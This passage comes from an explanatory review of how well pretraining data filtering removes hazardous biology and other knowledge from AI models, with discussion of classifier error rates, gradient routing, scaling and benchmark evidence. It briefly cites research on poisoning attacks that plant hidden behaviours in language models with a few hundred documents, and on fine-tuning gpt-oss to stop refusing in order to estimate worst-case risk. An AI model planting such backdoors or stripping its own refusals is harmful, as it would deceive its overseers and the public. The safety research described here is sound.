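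Removing part of a network can also push the probability of relevant words close to zero, which understates what the model has learned. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their Wikipedia results but not in the leakage figures, which may therefore be somewhat too low. They then trained the models further on biology text to see how quickly the knowledge returned. The SGTM and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million biology tokens to match the unfiltered model, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. A model that had unlearned biology after training needed only 13 million, which suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge.

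In principle, SGTM gives a developer two models from one training run, one with the reserved part and one without. With the default settings, though, the model with the reserved part was poor at biology, doing only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 15% of the compute. Looser blocking raised this to 70%, but also left more biology in the model after the reserved part was removed (12% instead of 1%).

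### GRAM and its four domains

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend gradient routing to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), is the one behind Anthropic and AE Studio's removable modules. It adds four small modules to every layer, one for each domain. GRAM isolates domains less strictly than SGTM's default version does. In the main experiment, text from a domain always updated that domain's module, but half the time it also updated the rest of the network.

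Roland and colleagues labelled the text by its source instead of using a classifier. The virology domain consists of papers from Europe PMC, a biomedical archive, and the cybersecurity domain consists of arXiv papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. The nuclear physics papers come from arXiv and a US Department of Energy repository. The programming domain is Lisp code. Each domain has about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text.

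These labels are easy to produce and consistent, but they are topic labels and probably miss a lot of text on those topics. The general text includes 13.4 billion tokens of educational web pages, which count as general whatever their subject. If 0.3% of that text were about virology, it would contain as much virology as the labelled papers. Both GRAM and the filtered models it was compared with would have learned from it, even in the runs that Roland and colleagues treat as fully labelled.

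In a separate experiment with models of 400 million parameters, half of the labels were removed. The filter treated the unlabelled text as general, while GRAM let that text update every module and the rest of the network. The filtered model predicted text in the four domains as well as an unfiltered model had after 85% of its training, so a filter that missed half the target text had little effect. The GRAM model did only as well as the unfiltered model had after 60% of its training. On general text, the equivalent figures were 99% for the filtered model and 96% for GRAM.

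GRAM's result is better but still far from ignorance. It isn't directly comparable with the 1% for SGTM on Wikipedia, because Shilov and colleagues compared models of different sizes rather than stages of one run. Roland and colleagues had to shrink the modules from 10% of the main component's width to 1.25% for this experiment, and a developer who doesn't know the miss rate would have trouble choosing the right size. In their blog post, Roland and colleagues leave open how well the method works when label errors aren't random, as is the case with a real classifier.

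### The dispute over scale

All these experiments used small models, and researchers disagree about how well filtering works in larger ones. The most direct evidence suggests that it becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that the compute slowdown grew steadily up to 1.8 billion parameters, even though their classifier was imperfect. Roland and colleagues found that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model learns mostly general language from virology papers, which it can also learn from other text, while a larger one learns more of the virology itself.

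But these comparisons are between models of the same size, and someone worried about weapons cares about how capable a model is in absolute terms rather than how far it lags behind an unfiltered one. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The same is true of document filtering in Rathi and Radford's experiments, where the largest filtered model matched an unfiltered one with about 330 million parameters, more than five times the size of their smallest model.

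Larger models may instead need fewer examples to learn something, so a handful of missed documents could be enough. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility themselves, and Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models will need increasingly accurate classifiers. Shilov and colleagues cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which reports that 250 malicious documents had a similar effect on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. However, those documents were designed to plant a hidden behaviour, which may be much easier to learn from a few examples than virology is.

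*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large, well-trained models can extract useful information even from very noisy text. This suggests that a large model could still learn something from poorly written or fragmentary documents. But the paper studies filtering for quality and doesn't test what a model learns from a few missed documents on one subject.

Glarou and Jaggi removed medical text from the training data of models of four sizes, then measured how much further training on medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size.

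| Parameters | After document filtering | After token filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million tokens |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.18 million tokens |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.18 million tokens |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 0.23 million tokens |

The largest model had about nine times as much training text as the smallest, yet after document filtering it needed slightly less medical text to catch up. This fits the view that a fixed number of documents can undo a filter at any model size. After token filtering, the amount needed rose with model size, though part of the last increase may have come from Glarou and Jaggi removing a larger share of tokens for the biggest model. Their test also makes catching up look easy, because the model saw the medical papers all at once, at the end of training, and only had to predict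 similar papers, which depends partly on learning their style.

The Deep Ignorance models, with 6.9 billion parameters, are larger than any that Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, or Glarou and Jaggi trained. They scored close to chance on the stricter biology tests even though the filter almost certainly missed some documents. This is good evidence that a filter doesn't have to be perfect for models of that size, but nobody knows how many documents it missed, and today's most capable models are far larger.

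The recall a classifier needs on a larger corpus depends on whether the share of missed documents matters or their number. Suppose one document in a thousand is hazardous and a classifier has 98% recall. It misses 8,200 documents in a corpus of 410 million and 82,000 in one ten times as large. The same classifier is adequate for both corpora if the share matters, but if the number does, a developer using the larger corpus needs 99.8% recall to be equally safe, and a test set would need thousands of hazardous documents to confirm it.

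An experiment could distinguish the two by varying both the miss rate and the model size. Rathi and Radford came closest to this when they flipped labels, but their largest model had only 521 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues found that SGTM's leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. That result is promising for gradient routing but doesn't settle the question for filters.

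## What labelled documents can show about a model's knowledge

In the experiments that varied the miss rate, the researchers knew how much target text reached the model. With a real corpus, a developer or outside auditor has only the classifier's flags. To use those flags to judge what a model knows, they have to estimate how much hazardous text the corpus contains, then predict what a model would learn from it. Either estimate can be too high or too low.

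### From the flagged share to prevalence

The classifier in the earlier example, with 98% recall and 99% specificity, flagged 1.097% of a corpus in which only 0.1% of documents were hazardous. The flagged share combines the hazardous documents it caught with the harmless ones it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

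prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With the correct error rates, the formula gives the true figure of 0.1%, but a tiny mistake in the assumed specificity is enough to make the result unusable.

| Specificity used in the formula | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | 0% (the formula gives a slightly negative number) |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.20% |

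Changing specificity by 0.1 percentage points adds or removes about 1,000 false positives per million documents, which is as many as there are hazardous documents. Recall matters much less, since using 90% instead of 98% raises the estimate only to 0.11%.

Measuring specificity to within 0.1 points would take about 38,000 hand-labelled harmless documents, and the estimate could still be anywhere from zero to 0.2%. Measuring it to within 0.01 points would take 3.8 million.

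The harmless test documents also have to resemble those in the corpus. The Deep Ignorance word list flagged 8.42% of the pretraining corpus, and on the test set with web pages it had 98.21% recall and 31% specificity. With these rates, the formula gives an impossible prevalence of −207%. If the test had understated specificity only slightly, the formula would have given a believable figure that was too low, and the error would have been harder to notice.

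*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) addresses a problem with the same structure, estimating the share of a benchmark's questions that a model saw in training. The method compares the model's behaviour on the benchmark with its behaviour on questions it has definitely seen and on questions it has not. It requires that a classifier reading only the text can't tell the seen questions from the unseen ones. In one audit of six cases, the two groups always came from different corpora and always failed this check. A hazard test set whose harmless documents are mostly biology papers would fail a similar comparison with ordinary web pages.

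Shihab and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the share, valid for any distribution of scores, but they found it too loose to be useful at realistic sample sizes. In the example above, the limit at 95% confidence would stay at zero until someone had labelled about 2.5 million harmless documents.

### Checking documents by hand

Experts can estimate prevalence without a specificity figure by reading a random sample of the flagged documents. This gives the precision on the corpus itself, and prevalence is the flagged share times precision, divided by recall. In the example, reading 1,000 flagged documents would put precision at about 8.9%, give or take 1.8 points. Flagged hazardous documents would then make up 0.08% to 0.12% of the corpus, a much narrower range than the correction gives after 38,000 readings.

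Experts can find the hazardous documents a classifier missed only by reading unflagged text. If a share q of the unflagged documents is hazardous, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so a sample with no hazardous documents rules out higher shares with 95% confidence.

The Deep Ignorance word list cleared about 375 million documents. If experts read 10,000 of them and found no target text, up to 0.03% of the cleared documents, or about 113,000, could still contain it. At one document a minute, one person would need about four weeks of full-time work to read the 10,000.

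The recall implied by a limit of 113,000 missed documents depends on how many target documents the list caught. Llama's labels suggest it caught about 3.9 million, which would mean a recall of at least 97%. But those labels cover proxy knowledge, a broad category. If the list caught only 50,000 truly dangerous documents, recall could be as low as 31%. Lowering the limit to 5,000 missed documents would require a sample of 225,000 with no target documents in it, which would take about two years to read.

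The calculation also assumes that the readers recognise hazardous text. If they miss half of it, the limit doubles. Mendu and colleagues' two specialists disagreed on a fair number of pages chosen for their connection to a harm, whereas someone checking unflagged text would see almost nothing relevant for days.

A developer can find misses faster by reading documents that scored just below the threshold, or those that a different kind of classifier flags. Neither method will find a hazardous document that both classifiers score very low.

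### Why misses are not random

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses a single figure for recall, but recall differs between kinds of document. The overall figure is an average weighted by each kind's share of the hazardous text. Test sets mostly contain the kinds that developers can collect easily.

Suppose a classifier has 98% recall on English scientific papers and 30% on everything else, and half of a corpus's hazardous documents are such papers. Its overall recall is 64%. If the true prevalence is 0.1% and the specificity is 99%, the classifier flags 1.063% of the corpus. A developer who tested it only on papers would use 98% recall to estimate prevalence from that flag rate and get 0.065%, about a third too low. Testing on more papers would make the estimate look more precise without correcting the error.

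Several kinds of text are likely to have low recall:

- Other languages. The Deep Ignorance classifier learned only from English text, and Casper and colleagues list the many languages of the web among the difficulties of filtering at scale.
- Forums. People abbreviate, use slang and spread a procedure over several replies.
- Transcripts. Speech recognition software often misspells technical names, so a word list may not match them.
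- Code. A program that exploits a software flaw may contain hardly any prose for a text classifier to recognise.

Other filters can also remove text about some groups more often than others. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl and looked at sentences that mention people. A list of offensive words removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 1.6% of those about men with origins in post-colonial countries. A quality filter, which keeps text resembling popular web pages, removed 33% and 43% respectively. These figures don't measure how often each filter was wrong, so some of the differences may be justified. But they make it hard to assume that a filter's errors are spread evenly.

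A developer could sort the unflagged documents by language and by WebOrganizer's 24 formats, then check a sample from each group. If the samples were large enough, this would show where the classifier misses hazardous documents. If reviewers read 10,000 documents, divided equally among the formats, and found nothing hazardous in one format, up to 0.7% of the unflagged documents in that format could still be hazardous.

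### When an estimate is too low or too high

The uncorrected flagged share overstates the true prevalence whenever false positives outnumber missed documents, as they usually do when the target is rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, even a classifier that misses half of the hazardous documents gives too high a figure unless its specificity is above 99.95%. A very strict threshold can make the figure too low instead, because it removes nearly all the false positives but misses more hazardous documents.

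Correcting for the error rates introduces different biases, and the step from prevalence to knowledge adds more.

| Estimate | Too low when | Too high when |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, from the flagged share alone | Missed documents outnumber false positives | False positives outnumber missed documents |
| Prevalence, after the correction | The classifier has lower recall or higher specificity on the corpus than on the test | The classifier has higher recall or lower specificity on the corpus than on the test |
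| A model's knowledge, from the flagged documents | Missed or harmless documents teach the same things | The flagged documents teach little of what matters |

### From unsafe images to unsafe output

Even a perfect estimate of prevalence would not show what a model learns. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, tested the connection between prevalence and learning by varying the share of unsafe images used to train image generators. They trained the same model on different collections, gave each version 10,000 prompts and scored the results with a safety classifier. Nine tenths of the prompts were attempts to elicit violence, nudity, self-harm or other unsafe content.

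| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Unsafe output rose with the share of unsafe training images, but less than proportionally. Increasing that share eightfold, from 1.2% to 9.6%, added less than six points. A category's share of the unsafe images was also a poor predictor of how much it raised unsafe output. In the 1.2% collection, which raised unsafe output by roughly four points, weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images but contributed only 0.8 points, while nudity made up 27.9% and contributed 1.8.

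The study also gives evidence on whether the share or the number of missed documents matters more. Models trained on one million images produced about as much unsafe output as models trained on eight million when 1.2% of the images in each collection were unsafe. When Friedrich and colleagues put all 96,000 unsafe images from the larger collection into the smaller one, unsafe output rose to 26.2%. The share therefore mattered more than the number. But every model trained for the same number of steps, so models trained on smaller collections saw each image more often. Language models usually train for longer on larger corpora, so the result may not hold for them.

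The most surprising result is that a model trained without any flagged images still produced unsafe output 16.6% of the time. One obvious possible explanation is that the classifier missed some unsafe images. Three other classifiers checked the collection, and a majority vote labelled only 1.0% of its images unsafe. Since a 1.2% share of unsafe images had added about four percentage points of unsafe output, a 1.0% share should add a little over three, which leaves about 13% unexplained. Friedrich and colleagues then trained a model only on images that all four classifiers labelled safe, and 13.6% of its output was still unsafe. Missed images thus seem to explain about three of the 16.6 points.

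They attribute much of the remainder to the model's ability to combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture, though they inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not observe the process. Part of the remainder depends on the text encoder, the component that interprets prompts. Replacing it with one designed to suppress unsafe concepts lowered the figure to 9.6%. The original encoder had been trained separately on other data, so labels on the image collection could not have revealed what it had learned.

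Later training also affected how often models produced unsafe output. After fine-tuning on attractive images that all four classifiers labelled safe, the model trained without flagged images produced unsafe output 25.3% of the time. Fine-tuning may simply have made it better at following prompts.

### Protein models that never saw a virus

Combining familiar objects in a picture is probably easier than working out an unfamiliar fact about a virus. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to biology. The researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences.

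The viral proteins were identified using a database that records which organism each protein comes from. This didn't involve a text classifier, so missed documents were presumably much less of a problem than they are on the web. The models were then tested on how well they ranked mutations by their measured effects on a protein. The score was a correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

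Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The correlation for a model trained without viral proteins rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23. Larger models therefore got better at predicting viral mutations by learning from non-viral proteins. Some of this improvement may have come from non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, which this filter left in.

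Maiwald and colleagues also trained a model with those close relatives removed, then fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before any fine-tuning. On 16 further sets of viral measurements, unrelated to the fine-tuning data, the gap closed by 33%. A model can therefore learn something useful about viruses from documents correctly labelled as containing nothing about them.

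The filtered models generalised to some extent from the remaining data, but the largest still ranked viral mutations clearly worse than its unfiltered counterpart. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that the models needed data from a viral family to predict its sequences well, and did not readily generalise from other families.

The effect of filtering also varied between virus families. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the average correlation by 0.342 in six sets of measurements on retroviruses, but by only 0.018 in nine sets on the family that includes influenza. No one could have predicted this difference from knowing only that the training data contained no viral proteins. The researchers trained one model for each setting, and this type of model is relatively weak on viral proteins even without filtering, so the exact figures could differ in other training runs or with other types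 of model.

### Using WMDP to build the classifier and to test the model

Developers can test a model's knowledge directly and compare the results with the labels. In biology, though, the labels and the knowledge test often come from the same benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from the same collection of papers that the WMDP questions came from, then used those questions to test their models. Chen and colleagues used WMDP questions both to test classifiers and to compare filters.

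This circularity makes the results look more general than they are. Suppose WMDP's topics cover 60% of the dangerous biology text in a corpus. A classifier built from WMDP might find 98% of the text on those topics and none of the rest, for an overall recall of 59%. Its published recall would still be 98%, and a model trained on the filtered corpus could score close to chance on WMDP even though 41% of the dangerous text remained in the corpus. The published results would look the same if WMDP covered 95% of the dangerous text, so they can't show how much it covers.

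Extending the results to other hazards requires an exam from a different source. The image study had a similar weakness, because one classifier both labelled the training images and scored the output. The study repeated the scoring with three other classifiers. For the model trained with no flagged images, the share of unsafe output ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% depending on the classifier. With all four classifiers, that model had the lowest share, and the share rose with the proportion of unsafe images in the training data.

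A model trained on WMDP questions may score well on WMDP only because it remembers the answers. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, using data that included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. They therefore measured the result with other tests. Because the questions are public, they may also have entered other models' corpora by accident.

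### What gpt-oss knows about biology

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 with weights that anyone can download, so outsiders can test what a large model knows when its developer has filtered its training data for hazardous content.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) briefly mentions that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content in the gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the filters as its Moderation API (a service that detects abusive content) and "safety classifiers", which also covered hateful and violent material. Neither description includes a definition of the target, a threshold, an error rate or the share of text removed. People outside the company therefore can't use these descriptions to estimate how much hazardous text remained, and can only infer it from what the models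 know.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta's risk assessment from May 2026, compares the larger version of gpt-oss with Llama 4 Maverick. The tests in the last two rows come from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and measure practical laboratory knowledge.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 86.3% | 86.4% |
| WMDP chemistry | 73.3% | 76.5% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 61.4% | 70.5% |
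| Virology Capabilities Test | 40.7% | 27.3% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 48.1% | 39.4% |

The two models score about the same on WMDP's biology questions, though gpt-oss should have done worse if the filter had removed much of what WMDP tests. The only clear gap on WMDP is in cybersecurity, which a CBRN filter doesn't target. Refusals don't explain the pattern, since Meta reports them on only 0.6% of the biology questions. On SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss did better than Maverick, although chance could explain the gap on the pathogen test.

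Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's own study, by Wallace and colleagues, for the finding that filtering was ineffective, but that study tested something slightly different. Besides applying the CBRN filter, OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability without this reduction. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

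This is evidence that halving the biology data had little effect. It is weaker evidence about the CBRN filter, because OpenAI may have used that filter for o4-mini too. Halving is also milder than filtering, because small amounts of target text quickly restored knowledge in the miss-rate experiments. Meta's later scores are separate evidence that gpt-oss kept a good deal of biological knowledge, but they have their own confounds.

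### Reasoning effort and guessable questions

Meta ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning effort, at which it writes out a long chain of thought before answering. Maverick has no such setting. In OpenAI's tests, going from low to high effort raised gpt-oss's score from 85.9% to 90.0% on MMLU and from 67.1% to 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's table of scores by effort doesn't include WMDP. If effort made a similar difference on WMDP's biology questions, gpt-oss would score between 73% and 82% on them at low effort, below Maverick.

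Extra reasoning could help a model infer a fact that the filter had removed, or it could help it guess. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that reasoning models do surprisingly well on multiple-choice benchmarks when they see only the options. Some of their strategies are shallow, but others take skill, such as working out the missing question.

A model can answer some of WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions correctly without knowing the biology. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. It also reports that Gemma 2B, a small Google model, answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. For 39 of these, it did so even without seeing the question.

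But guessing can't account for most of gpt-oss's score. O'Brien and colleagues found 405 questions, 31.8% of the total, that three models could all answer from the options alone. Even if gpt-oss got all of these right, it had to answer about 80% of the others correctly to reach 86.3%. SecureBio's tests are also harder to guess, because a model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

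gpt-oss therefore seems able to answer most questions about WMDP's biology topics, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's classifiers missed most of the relevant text. The classifiers may have been meant to catch only explicit weapons material, and so correctly passed the virology papers that teach proxy knowledge. Alternatively, they may have missed many documents, or the model may have inferred answers from harmless text. Comparing gpt-oss with Maverick can't separate these explanations, because the two models differ in size, data and training as well as filtering. Separating them would require comparing gpt-oss with an otherwise similar model trained on unfiltered text, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

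### What other developers disclose

Most developers publish too little for anyone to do even this much. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked for descriptions of harm filtering in 55 technical reports on language models and their datasets. They found that recent reports tend to be vaguer than earlier ones and rarely come with the filtering code. They found no mention of a filtering method for ten of the models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Their survey covers abusive and biased text, but a developer that doesn't describe its toxicity filter is unlikely to give error rates for a CBRN classifier.

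Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company filtered out sexual content and sensitive personal data, and the report lists detection tailored to individual harms as future work. In the company's own comparison of 13 open-weight models, Beam scored highest on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, at 61%.

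This fits the idea that an unfiltered corpus produces a knowledgeable model, but it is weak evidence, because a ranking like this can't show which developers filtered their data. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, scored 60.7%, and Beam came only eighth on SecureBio's test of general molecular biology. All 13 models, including gpt-oss, scored above 48% on the pathogen test, where the reference score for human experts is 31%.

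Outsiders could estimate the prevalence of hazardous documents and put an upper bound on how many the classifier missed if a developer published the share of documents its classifier flagged, the precision on a random sample of those, and the number of unflagged documents that experts had read and found hazardous.
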